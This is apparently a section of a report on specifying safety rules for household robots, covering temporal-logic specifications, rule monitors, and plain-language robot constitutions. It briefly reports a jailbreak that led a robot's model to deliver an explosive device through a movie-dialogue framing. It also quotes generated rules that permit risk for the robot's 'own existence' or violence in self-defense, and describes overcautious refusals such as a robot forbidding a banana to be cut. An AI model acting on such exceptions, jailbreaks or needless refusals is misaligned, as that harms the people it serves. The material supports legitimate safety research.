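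SLEEC rules would be more useful in a safety argument if a body other than the manufacturer ran the process. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shared collections of requirements for particular kinds of application. A care home could then start from rules that others had already examined, and a regulator could compare products against them.

### General principles in place of rules

Some regulators rely on principles because the systems they oversee have too little in common. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) contrasts cars and aircraft, which have clear rules for human operators, with the space and nuclear sectors, where applications are more likely to differ. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site must make the case that a system is safe, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses that case.

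The ONR can therefore assess a robot unlike any before it. But its guides are more descriptive than prescriptive, so engineers struggle to turn them into formal specifications.

Expert discussion of particular robots can still reveal hazards. In workshops that Luckcuck and Farrell ran with the ONR, participants examined two laser-cutting robots and two for remote handling or maintenance. They recognized that if a robot breaks down, people may have to go back into the hazardous area it was meant to keep them out of. Stopping in place is therefore a poor fallback state for such a robot.

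Principles also need someone to enforce them. Participants at a workshop on space security reported that other organizations often disregard the European Space Agency's launch rules and can still launch satellites. The nuclear approach might suit a hospital that can afford experts and answers to a regulator, but it would be hard to repeat for every household that buys a robot.

### Authorization for one robot, one task and one site

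A permit to work allows named people to do one job in one place, and an employer could do something similar for robots. Eide and Holt (2026) proposed such a scheme in *ARC* in September. The scheme is untested and comes from a company, Wybe Labs, which also drafted the certification program it relies on. Each authorization, or "grant", covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. A robot could therefore be allowed to work unsupervised in a warehouse but still need supervision in a care home.

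In the care-home example, a robot starts by delivering meals under supervision. Before it may work more independently, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours at the site with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also follow the prescribed fallback steps at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved near misses or injuries. A near miss automatically suspends the permission to work more independently, and any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it. The robot has no authority over medication, so if a resident says "Give me my insulin", it should refuse, alert the nursing staff and record the request.

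Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated these thresholds with data. Meeting the intervention limit, which allows one intervention in 400 hours, is weak evidence on its own. If interventions happen independently at a constant rate, a robot that averages almost 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit, still has a 5% chance of passing.

Under the proposal, evidence from an institution can't support a grant for a private home. This precaution is sensible because a care home has trained staff and more predictable routines. But a household robot that worked two hours a day would take 200 days to accumulate 400 hours, and somebody would have to supervise it throughout.

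No public authority appears to issue such grants for general-purpose robots. The closest independent schemes cover drones and robotaxis. In the EU, drone operators generally need authorization for riskier flights from a national aviation authority, which reviews the specific operation and its location. California limits robotaxi companies to approved areas and conditions. Both schemes need an authority with enough staff to review applications, which is feasible for a few hundred operators but not for millions of kitchens.

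### Rules in the home

Families rarely write their rules down, and may not notice they have any until a guest breaks one. The rules can also be intricate. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (He et al., 2018) surveyed 425 people about who should be allowed to use which functions of smart-home devices. Their answers varied greatly with the function, even within one device, and with who would be using it, such as a spouse, a child or a babysitter. Some of the rules they wanted also depended on the time of day or on where someone was. The study covered devices such as lights and locks, and a robot that can carry things from room to room would need many more such rules.

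A robot can learn some house rules from examples. Wu and colleagues built *TidyBot* (2023) because people differ in where they put things. Its language model infers a general rule from where a person keeps a few items, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. On a benchmark, these rules gave the right place for 91.2% of objects that were not among the examples. That accuracy is impressive for laundry but would be dangerously low for medicine. A robot that learns from examples also learns the family's bad habits. If the family has always kept bleach under the sink within a toddler's reach, the robot will learn to put it there.

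Residents can also disagree about the rules. One parent may want the robot to clean their teenager's room while the other considers the room private, and the teenager has a view too. Managers can settle such questions in a workplace, but in a home, whoever set up the robot's account may set the rules by default, and a guest or live-in caregiver may have no say.

House rules also change, sometimes in the middle of a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient whose new consent settings allow only partial tracking and take effect while a system is monitoring the patient's vital signs outdoors. The system violates the new consent if it continues, but fails to monitor the patient if it stops. Rule-checking software can find this conflict in advance, but only if the developer has anticipated the change.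 Calinescu and colleagues note that a user's preferences may remain unknown until the robot is in use.

In a workplace, the employer makes the rules, the staff bear much of the risk, and an inspector can intervene, but at home the person who makes the rules may also be the person most at risk. Fleming and Brayne (*Inability to get up after falling*, 2008) followed 110 people over 90 for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Call alarms were widely available, but nobody used them in most of the falls that led to a wait that long.

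An old woman might tell her robot never to call anyone if she falls. She is entitled to take risks with her own life that an employer could not impose on staff, and few people would want a robot that overruled them in their own home. But the manufacturer can't cite her instruction as evidence that the robot's behavior is safe. She may have given it when she was well, without imagining a broken hip. And if she lives in an apartment building, she has no right to tell the robot to ignore the smoke alarm, because a fire would also endanger her neighbors.

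## Task specifications and their unstated conditions

House rules apply to everything a robot does in a home, but most instructions concern a single job. "Clean the kitchen" names a goal and leaves out nearly everything else that a careful person would consider. To judge the result, a tester needs a task specification, which states what the robot must achieve and what it must avoid meanwhile. It has three parts:

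- a goal, such as clean counters
- constraints that hold throughout the task, such as a ban on mixing bleach and ammonia
- conditions that must hold when the robot stops, such as a stove that is off

An owner who asks a robot to clean the counters may not mention the stove, so it is easy to forget that the stove must also be safe when the robot finishes. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and act on their own, notes that a robot can achieve its goal and still leave a person, an appliance or an object in a dangerous state. It therefore recommends checking safety throughout a task and again at the end.

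### Writing the conditions in temporal logic

Engineers can write all three parts in temporal logic, the language they also use for formalized traffic rules. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. For a robot's task, they treat a run as a finite series of steps. At each step, a basic statement such as "the pan is cool" is either true or false, and words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" connect the steps:

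always not (bleach touches ammonia)

eventually (the counters are clean)

(the pan stays on the stove) until (the pan is cool)

The first formula is false for the whole run if the two chemicals touch at even one step. The second is true if the counters are clean at any step, so it remains true even if the robot wipes them at step 40 and spills coffee on them at step 90. A goal should therefore usually require the condition to hold at the end of the run. The third formula forbids the robot to move the pan while it is hot and requires the pan to cool at some point during the run.

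A program can turn each formula into an automaton, which is a diagram of states with arrows between them. The automaton for the pan starts in a waiting state. It moves to "satisfied" when the pan cools, or to "violated" if the robot lifts the pan too early, and no arrow leads out of "violated". This lets the automaton track the order of events. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a paper on testing robot arms, notes that several earlier safety tests mainly checked each moment separately, which makes ordering hard to express. For example, a picture of a pan in a cupboard doesn't show whether the pan was hot when the robot put it there.

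### "Clean the kitchen" in full

Suppose a family with a two-year-old asks a robot to clean the kitchen. Dirty dishes are piled up, and a frying pan is sitting on a lit burner. A reasonable first specification has four conditions:

| Condition | Formula | What the robot must be able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen is clean | at the end (counters clean and dishes put away) | What counts as clean |
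| No toxic gas | always not (bleach touches ammonia) | What every bottle, bucket and cloth contains |
| No fire | at the end (every burner off) | The setting of every burner |
| No burns | always not (something hot is within the child's reach) | How hot things are and how far the child can reach |

If the engineer had thought of only the first two, the robot could move the frying pan to a low table to wipe around the burner, clean the counters with diluted bleach, wash the dishes, put them away and stop. Both formulas would be true, so the program would report a success even though the burner was still lit and the hot pan was at the height of the child's face.

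The last two conditions rule out this run. On the next attempt, the robot turns off the burner and pushes the pan to the back of the counter, but it leaves the bucket of bleach solution on the floor. The engineer adds a rule about poisons. The robot then empties the bucket but leaves a chair beside the counter, and a child who climbs on it can reach the pan. Some added rules also cause new problems. The rule about burners makes the robot turn off the heat under a pot of chicken stock that the owner had left to simmer, and somebody may eat the stock after it has stood warm all afternoon.

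A list of constraints written one by one is never complete, because many hazards come from combinations of ordinary things. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), Yang, Raman and colleagues tested a robot planner in simulated homes with an average of 105 objects each. A home with 105 objects has 5,460 possible pairs and 187,460 possible groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but someone has to identify the ones that aren't, and those can change when a child or a visitor enters the room.

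Rules about objects' properties shorten the list. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) records 60 properties, such as "fragile" and "microwavable", for 262 kinds of objects and fixtures. One rule against heating anything that is not cookable then covers every such object in every heating appliance. The existing rules apply to a new object once someone records its properties. But a hazard can depend on a property that nobody thought to record, such as whether a child could climb on the object.

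### Missing, ambiguous and unobservable conditions

If the child burns a hand on the pan, there are at least three possible explanations, each requiring a different repair. The specification may have had no rule about hot objects, in which case somebody has to add one. It may have required the robot to keep hot objects "out of reach" without specifying how far a two-year-old can reach. If the engineer assumed 60 centimeters but the child could reach 80, somebody has to clarify the rule, with a measurement or by asking the parents. Or the rule may have been complete and exact, but the robot's camera could not tell that the pan was hot. Rewriting the rule would not fix that, so the robot needs a temperature sensor, or it should treat any pan near the stove as hot.

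*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) gives an example in which two of these problems look alike. An owner asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot checks only that its arm stays clear of the pitcher, it can still pull the pitcher off the table, because its rule doesn't cover the cord. The same thing could happen if the robot has a rule about cords but can't see whether this one passes through the handle. Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask the user before it moves the lamp. They recommend treating such unresolved facts as unknown rather than safe.

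Sometimes a robot can't get the information it needs by looking again. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk before serving it. An unlabeled spray bottle in the kitchen is a similar problem. The ban on mixing bleach and ammonia is clear, but the robot can't apply it without knowing what is in the bottle. It could refuse to use any unlabeled cleaner, which would be safe and only slightly inconvenient.

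### Enforcing rules that people write

Safety Chip, a system by Yang and colleagues, enforces rules while a language model plans a robot's actions. A person writes the rules in English, and GPT-4 translates each one into temporal logic. An expert then checks the formulas, which is easier than writing them from scratch. The software combines the formulas into one automaton and tests every action the planner proposes against it. If an action would break a rule, the software blocks it, explains the violation to the planner and asks for another action.

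Yang and colleagues tried this on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. The results for tasks that involved handling objects were:

| System | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that did not know the rules | 94% | 30% |
| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not checked by an expert | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by an expert | 98% | 100% |

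They then gave a four-legged Spot robot two tasks with up to ten rules. The robot broke no rules with Safety Chip. When the rules were only in the prompt, it followed all of them in 34% of runs, and in no run with more than five rules. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. Safety Chip stopped the robot, while the other planners still tried to finish the task.

A planner built on a current model would probably follow the prompt better than GPT-4 did in 2023. Safety Chip blocks every action that would violate the formulas, and the experiment counted violations of those same formulas, so a score of about 100% is almost guaranteed as long as the software knows the true state of the home. In the simulated tests, it took that state directly from the simulator. Many of the rules were also arbitrary, such as turning on the coffee machine before picking up a book. The experiment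 is good evidence that software can make a planner conform to written rules, but it doesn't test whether the rules would keep anyone safe.

Safety Chip checks steps such as "put the book on the shelf", but a robot can still drop the book while carrying out a permitted step. SafeManip checks the movements themselves. It has ten templates in temporal logic, which Huang and colleagues based partly on an OSHA technical manual and, for hygiene, the US Food Code. One template requires the robot to hold an object stably until release. Another forbids a gripper that has touched raw food from touching clean things until the gripper is sanitized. The software fills in the objects for each task and counts both the violations and the times a rule applied, so a robot doesn't look safe merely because it failed early and hardly touched anything.

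Huang and colleagues tested seven robot models. Five of them attempted 50 simulated kitchen tasks 50 times each, and between 29% and 42% of runs broke at least one rule. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, but every model also broke rules in runs that achieved the goal. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful runs had more violations per occasion than the average run, about 0.10 compared with 0.06, though all of them would have passed a test that checked only the finished plate.

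Huang and colleagues also tried putting the safety rules into one model's prompt, but this was a poor substitute for a monitor, at least for that model. A long list of rules reduced the share of runs with a violation from 71.8% to 65.1%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 43.9% to 6.9%.

All these figures depend on perfect information, because SafeManip reads contacts and positions from the simulator. A real robot would have to infer from its sensors whether its gripper had touched raw chicken, and would sometimes be wrong. Huang and colleagues say this is the main obstacle to using the templates on hardware.

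### Rules that a model writes

People can't write rules in advance for every object in every home, so some researchers use a model to generate them as needed. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot arm. The system builds a three-dimensional map of the scene with labeled objects from camera images, then prompts GPT-4o for rules about the object the robot is holding. For a cup of water near a laptop, the rules are that the cup must stay upright and must not pass above the laptop, and that the arm should move cautiously near the laptop. A dry sponge may pass over the laptop freely.

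A control barrier function turns such answers into limits on movement. It is a function h that is positive where the robot may be and zero at the boundary of the forbidden region. A filter changes the robot's commands as little as possible while keeping

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. If h is the distance to the boundary in meters and α is 0.25 per second, a robot 2 meters away may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 0.4 meters the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at the boundary it is zero. A smaller α makes the robot more cautious.

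Brunke and colleagues recorded 40 movements with each of three setups. With no filter, an arm carrying water near books broke a constraint 70% of the time, and with an ordinary collision filter it did so 65% of the time. With the semantic filter, the arm broke no constraints in any scene. In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove.

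As with Safety Chip, the zero measures conformance, here to constraints the system generated itself. Brunke and colleagues separately compared the generated constraints with a set of more than 50 that people had specified. GPT-4o found 99% of the set when the system prompted it about one pair of objects at a time. But only 60% of the constraints it produced were in the set, so it also restricted many movements that the researchers considered harmless. They had adjusted the prompt on this same set until the results were good enough, so results in an unfamiliar kitchen could well be worse.

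Mobile robots face a similar problem when they enter an unfamiliar building. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, which infers rules from camera images as the robot moves. A vision-language model names the relevant things in the image and combines them with "on", "near", "around" or "between". It might allow the robot "on" the floor and forbid the area "around" a wet floor sign or "between" traffic cones. Other software finds these areas in the image and projects them onto a map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of the forbidden ones.

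CORE succeeded in 95% of 60 simulated runs. In 30 of them, the robot's ordinary controller was taking it somewhere unsafe, and CORE prevented this in 28. A version that used rules written by a language model before the robot set off, without any images, prevented it in only 5. This is fairly direct evidence that general rules written in advance miss many hazards, at least when a language model writes them.

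On a real Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. In one failure, the model wrote an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified an object or put the boundary in the wrong place. The robot never crossed a boundary that the system had placed correctly, so better enforcement would have prevented none of these failures. Tsai and colleagues likewise conclude from the trials that a reliable filter can't guard against something its rule doesn't capture.

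The simulated failures were similar. In a hospital, the model detected a trash can and a table but missed the wet floor sign, so no rule kept the robot away from it. The model also needs more than four seconds to interpret an image, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers over 2 meters in that time. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of trips will be safe if their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right. Even then, a household robot making 20 comparable trips a day could enter an unsafe area twice a day on average.

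Even a correct rule leaves details undecided, such as how much room a forklift needs. CORE marks the area "around" a hazard by widening its outline in the image by a fixed number of pixels. The same number of pixels covers twice the width at 6 meters as at 3, so the room the robot gives a forklift depends partly on how far away the robot was when it saw the forklift.

### When the system writes its own specification

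Traffic law is valuable in a safety argument partly because the manufacturer did not write it. In Brunke's filter and in CORE, a model generates the rules from its common-sense knowledge, and the same system then has to follow them. Suppose a kitchen robot's model lacks the information that a certain glass cleaner contains ammonia, so it generates no rule about the cleaner. Because the monitor checks only the model's rules, it records no violation when the robot sprays the cleaner on a counter that is still wet with bleach.

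A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a planner overlooks 5% of hazards and an unrelated rule writer also overlooks 5%, both will overlook the same hazard in only 0.25% of cases. If they are one model with one set of blind spots, the figure stays at 5%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Rules from the robot's own model can still make it safer. When Brunke and colleagues asked GPT-4o for all the constraints in a scene at once, it found 78% of those on their list. When they asked about one pair at a time, it found 99%. A model may therefore miss a hazard that it would identify if asked directly, which is a good reason to build such a filter. But a developer who scores the robot against the filter's rules learns only whether the robot's behavior is consistent with its own model.

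One remedy is for people to review the rules. Expert checking raised the share of Safety Chip runs without a violation from 94% to 100% in the object-handling tasks and from 84% to 100% in a simpler test about moving between rooms. However, those experts were comparing formulas with English sentences, which let them catch a wrong translation but would not have shown them that a sentence about glass cleaner was missing. Few homeowners can read temporal logic, and nobody can review rules that a robot generates every few seconds. Review is more practical before sale, when a manufacturer could have outsiders examine the rules its model writes for a few thousand sample kitchens.

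A separate model could write or check the rules instead. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for keeping safety enforcement outside the model that directs the robot, so that the model's errors can't disable it. They also concede that software for checking plans often assumes a complete and correct specification, and that language models used as checkers can hallucinate. Separate models may also be less independent than they seem. Two models trained on much the same text may both lack information about the same cleaner, and Tsai and colleagues warn that a planner and a monitor can both rely on the same outdated picture of the room. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* adds that people need to validate a language model's verdicts. A developer could measure how much two models' errors overlap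 by testing both on hazards that people had identified and counting how many both missed.

Fixed templates limit what a model can get wrong. CORE's four terms limit it only slightly, since the model still chooses which objects they apply to. SafeManip's templates are more independent because people wrote them, drawing on public safety and hygiene texts that no robot manufacturer controls. But Huang and colleagues used a language model to fill in some of the object properties, checking the results against real settings. If the glass cleaner's entry doesn't mention ammonia, no template can add it. None of the ten templates deals specifically with mixing chemicals, so someone would have to notice that gap too.

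Finally, the robot can ask the user, who is independent of the manufacturer and knows things that no model could supply, such as whether the stock is meant to simmer. Tsai and colleagues point out that not everybody who talks to the robot should be able to change its rules. For example, if the homeowner has closed a room to the robot, a guest's request to fetch something from it doesn't lift that restriction. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that defers to people too readily can overwhelm them and slow everything down. The user may not know what is in the glass cleaner either. And a robot asks only when it detects that it is unsure, so if its model wrongly classifies the cleaner as harmless, the robot will use it without asking.

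## Robot constitutions written in plain language

A robot constitution is a set of behavior rules in ordinary language. Developers put it in the prompt of the AI model that directs a robot, or use it to train the model. Almost anyone can read "I should avoid dropping objects from a height" and decide whether they agree, whereas few homeowners could check the formulas in the previous section. A constitution can also apply to requests nobody anticipated, because the model interprets the rules in each new situation.

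### From Asimov's laws to AutoRT

Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Each law is reasonable, but in the story they fail together when a robot on Mercury has orders to fetch a vital material from a dangerous pool. The second law makes it approach the pool and the third makes it retreat, so it runs in circles until a man deliberately puts himself at risk and the first law takes over.

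For decades engineers had no way to build laws written in plain language into robots. Asked in 2009 why they had not done so, roboticists replied, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed this obstacle because they can take English sentences as input. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional training for chatbots. The model critiques its own draft answers against a list of written principles and revises them, and the results replace many of the human ratings developers would otherwise collect for training.

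Google DeepMind brought the idea to robots with AutoRT, a system that sent robots around office buildings to collect training data. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's handwritten constitution. Its foundational rules adapted Asimov's laws, and its safety rules discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, and electrical equipment. Embodiment rules described the robot's limits, such as having only one arm, which ruled out opening a fridge and taking out a drink at the same time. People could add a command through an optional guidance rule.

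In AutoRT, a vision-language model described what the robot's camera saw, and a language model with the constitution in its prompt proposed tasks. The proposals did not always follow the prompt, so a language model then checked each one and either assigned a way of doing it or gave a reason for rejecting it. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, with one person usually supervising three to five robots.

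Ahn and colleagues warn that even correctly prompted models come with no guarantee of safety, and they supplemented the constitution with conventional robot controls. They could use crude rules because a robot that collects data can skip anything difficult, but a household robot that avoided everything sharp, fragile or electrical could not load a dishwasher.

### Generating rules from altered pictures

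Handwritten rules tend to miss rare situations. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, therefore had AI models write the rules, in four steps:

1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices from cameras on robots and on people's heads.
2. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene more hazardous, such as adding a small child, and an image generator made the change.
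3. The vision-language model invented several roles for a robot in the new scene. For each role it wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions.
4. It also wrote rules that would prevent the undesirable actions.

In one case the models added a chainsaw to a picture of a dining table. A construction robot told to demolish the table should pick up the saw, but a robot butler clearing dinner should not swing it around. One resulting rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Other pictures led to more ordinary rules, such as keeping non-compostable items out of compost bins.

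Sermanet and colleagues also drew test questions from injury reports that a US system collects from about 100 hospital emergency departments. Starting from 338,265 cases recorded in 2023, a model generated a scene set just before each injury. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the question is whether forgetting the guard is undesirable. The reports could also be used to generate rules, but the main constitutions the group tested came entirely from the altered pictures.

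Thousands of separate rules overlap, so the next step merges them. A program adds a rule to the constitution only if a language model finds that the constitution does not already cover it and that it creates no ethical conflict. A language model then invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats the process with another situation.

Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot surgeon could refuse to make the first cut in a life-saving operation. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm, which permits the surgery but replaces a fairly strict prohibition with the robot's estimate of which action does less harm.

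The group also amended a deliberately empty rule: "Do what you think you should do as yourself in this situation." After ten rounds, the rule had become a paragraph about conflicting duties and long-term consequences, with an instruction to seek "the least harmful outcome for all affected parties". This one-rule constitution's score rose from 53% to 70.9%, though the model received no new information about safety.

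### What the agreement scores measure

The group's ASIMOV benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people have labeled only 1,140 of them. Nearly all the rest are for generating rules or training models. In a typical question, the model receives a scene, a role and an instruction, and must decide whether the instruction violates the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of verdicts that match people's judgments of whether the instruction is undesirable. Guessing gives about 50% agreement.

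With the best constitution, the model's judgments matched human ones 84.3% of the time, averaged over two conditions, so roughly one in six differed. In the normal condition, the model applied the constitution. In the adversary condition, the prompt told it to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. This condition imitates a compromised model and tests how much guidance the text itself provides.

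| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Do what a good person would do" and its converse, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
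| 128 rules from pictures after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best constitution made much less difference to a model that was working normally, raising agreement from 83.6% to 87.7%. The comparison is also uneven, because a model without a constitution is asked the vaguer question of whether the instruction is undesirable. A constitution that said only "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. With 1,140 labels, each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the best constitution's lead over "Do no harm" could be chance. Its score is also likely to be partly luck, because it was the highest of 339. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores of short constitutions may mostly reflect the underlying model.

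Long constitutions did better in the adversary condition. A model with inverted values can apply "Do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of goodness, but it will misapply "Do what a good person would do". However, the best constitution is around 50,000 words long, and the robot's model would have to process all of it for every check. A 32-rule constitution of 12,545 characters averaged 82.3% and seems a better compromise.

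Five rounds of amendment raised the average for the 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Merging rules also had mixed results. Before any amendment, 128 merged rules averaged 74.5%, compared with 77.9% for 128 rules picked at random.

On the injury questions, the model's answers matched the human labels 89.7% of the time without a constitution and 94.7% with six rules generated from pictures. This is encouraging because the rules came from a different source than the questions. But the test had only 319 instructions, and many described possible actions by a person rather than a robot.

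An agreement score also counts all mistakes equally. Refusing to wipe a clean table counts the same as leaving a kitchen with the stove on, although a safety argument depends on how often the second kind of mistake occurs. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues class the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. All the scores in the table come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and the next section covers later versions of the benchmark.

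The group says its constitutions are "meant for research purposes only, and not intended for deployments requiring safety guarantees", so a manufacturer could not cite these scores as evidence that its robot is safe.

### The case for a constitution as a specification

Written rules can be useful even if a model already has enough common sense to write them. Sermanet and colleagues argue that models differ in what they have learned, and that the small, fast models suited to robots may lack knowledge that larger ones have. A shared text gives all of them the same standard. People can also inspect and change it, which they can't do with common sense stored inside a model.

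One generated rule, for example, barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. A family would delete this rule because the robot could hardly leave the room, but some healthcare facilities might keep it. A factory could add a rule that robots freeze when people are near, which wouldn't suit a hospital, where robots need to work close to people. Such edits take minutes and require no programming.

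A model can also cite the rule it applied. When the group's system evaluated an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on, it reported a violation, cited rule 2 on fire and electrical hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first. If a robot made a mistake, an investigator could compare its action with the cited rule and ask whether the rule was wrong (adequacy) or the model had misapplied it (conformance). The citation is weaker evidence of what caused the decision, because the model writes its own explanation and might have reached the same verdict without the rule.

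If many manufacturers adopted the same constitution, a visitor could learn once what to expect from any of their household robots, much as pedestrians know what to expect at a red light. No other candidate in this report could do this so easily. But this would work only if the constitution were short enough to read, and the short ones provided the least protection against a compromised model.

### Vague terms and conflicting rules

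The first of the 32 rules in the table requires the robot's actions to be "safe and appropriate for the context". Nobody has defined what that means in a living room, so the rule restates the problem. Four of the rules tell the robot to follow protocols. A hospital has protocols for fires and hazardous materials, but most homes have none, and the constitution doesn't supply them.

Merging did not remove every conflict either. One 64-rule constitution requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", but also to activate emergency systems without hesitation when a situation becomes unsafe. If a fire starts while the residents are asleep, the robot can't obey both rules. Most models would presumably sound the alarm, and would be right to, but that decision would come from the model's judgment.

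Some generated rules contain alarming exceptions. After two rounds of amendment, a 24-rule constitution required the robot to put safety first unless taking more risk would serve "a greater good for humanity or for my own existence". In a small test, this constitution caught all seven driving commands from a model that attackers had manipulated. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a companion paper, reports constitutions that the group generated from science fiction. One rule, derived from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", forbids violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", which implies that a robot may attack a person to protect itself. A human reviewer would probably catch that exception in a list of 32 short rules, but could easily miss it in 50,000 words.

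Traffic law, like a robot constitution, uses vague terms such as "sufficient distance" and "reasonable care". But it also has exact rules about red lights and speed limits, and people outside the car determine what the vague terms mean. Courts interpret them in deciding cases, examiners apply them in driving tests, and engineers turn "safe distance" into a formula whose values an outsider can dispute. If a constitution requires a robot to handle objects with care, the model that must follow the rule also determines what "care" means, usually just before it acts.

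The same constitution may lead to different decisions when used with another model. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws produced 87.6% agreement when used with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 92.0% when used with GPT-4 Turbo. The test was small, so the gap could be partly chance, but a manufacturer can't assume that a constitution tested on one model will work equally well on its successor.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI constitutions with laws and points out that people struggle to interpret written rules consistently. Legal systems manage this partly by recording decisions that later courts can follow. The amendments by counterexample look a little like case law, since each one settles a hard case. But a court hears from the people involved, while here a language model invents both the case and the ruling.

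Developers can also avoid relying on the language model to interpret the rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes law as symbolic rules that can block a robot's action before the robot takes it. A learned model predicts what the action would do, and a separate layer applies the rules to that prediction. The researchers could add rules while the system was running. Symbolic encoding makes the rules' meaning much more stable, but someone must first translate each law into symbols, and a wrong prediction can still lead to a wrong verdict.

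### Rules as one defense among several

In an April 2026 paper in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue that robots need layered safeguards that take context into account. Pouring hot water into a mug is fine, for example, and pouring it onto a hand is not, although the movement may be the same. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarizes their proposal as three complementary defenses:

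- clearer and more explicit rules for the AI, such as constitutions in its prompt
- safety checks at several stages of the robot's system
- training data that teaches the model which actions are safe in which situations

People can talk a model out of following its rules, which is a reason to want more than rules. In one experiment, researchers got a robot's model to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards, by presenting their instructions as movie dialogue. A constitution in the prompt is also only text, so an attacker can try to override it by adding more text.

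In a separate essay, *AI robots can go rogue*, the paper's co-author Barez (2026) notes that streets have well-defined laws while a kitchen, school or hospital room has no equivalent. Barez proposes relying less on the model's judgment by adding a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These measures would suit a robot that folds laundry, but one that helps a man out of bed has to enter the zone, so its safety would still depend on judgments about when and how to touch him.

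Google DeepMind also treats rules as one layer. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. As the previous section explained, this works only to the extent that the holes don't line up. The company designs its models to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but it says this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also tells people who want to test the models that they are responsible for using them safely. A hospital's engineers might be able to accept that responsibility, but a family could do little to fulfil it.

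Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI models on September 14, 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) says the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

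An explicit ranking is an improvement on an unordered list of 32 rules because it settles some conflicts in advance. But failing at a task, which is usually harmless for a program that edits documents, can be dangerous for a robot. Suppose a model that follows the code is directing a robot that has lifted a woman halfway from her bed to a chair, and her son tells it to shut down. If it cuts power immediately, she may fall. The robot should put her down safely first, so a version of the code for robots would need to define a fallback state for each kind of task. It would also need to specify whose control counts when the woman and her son disagree.

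### Who should write and approve a constitution

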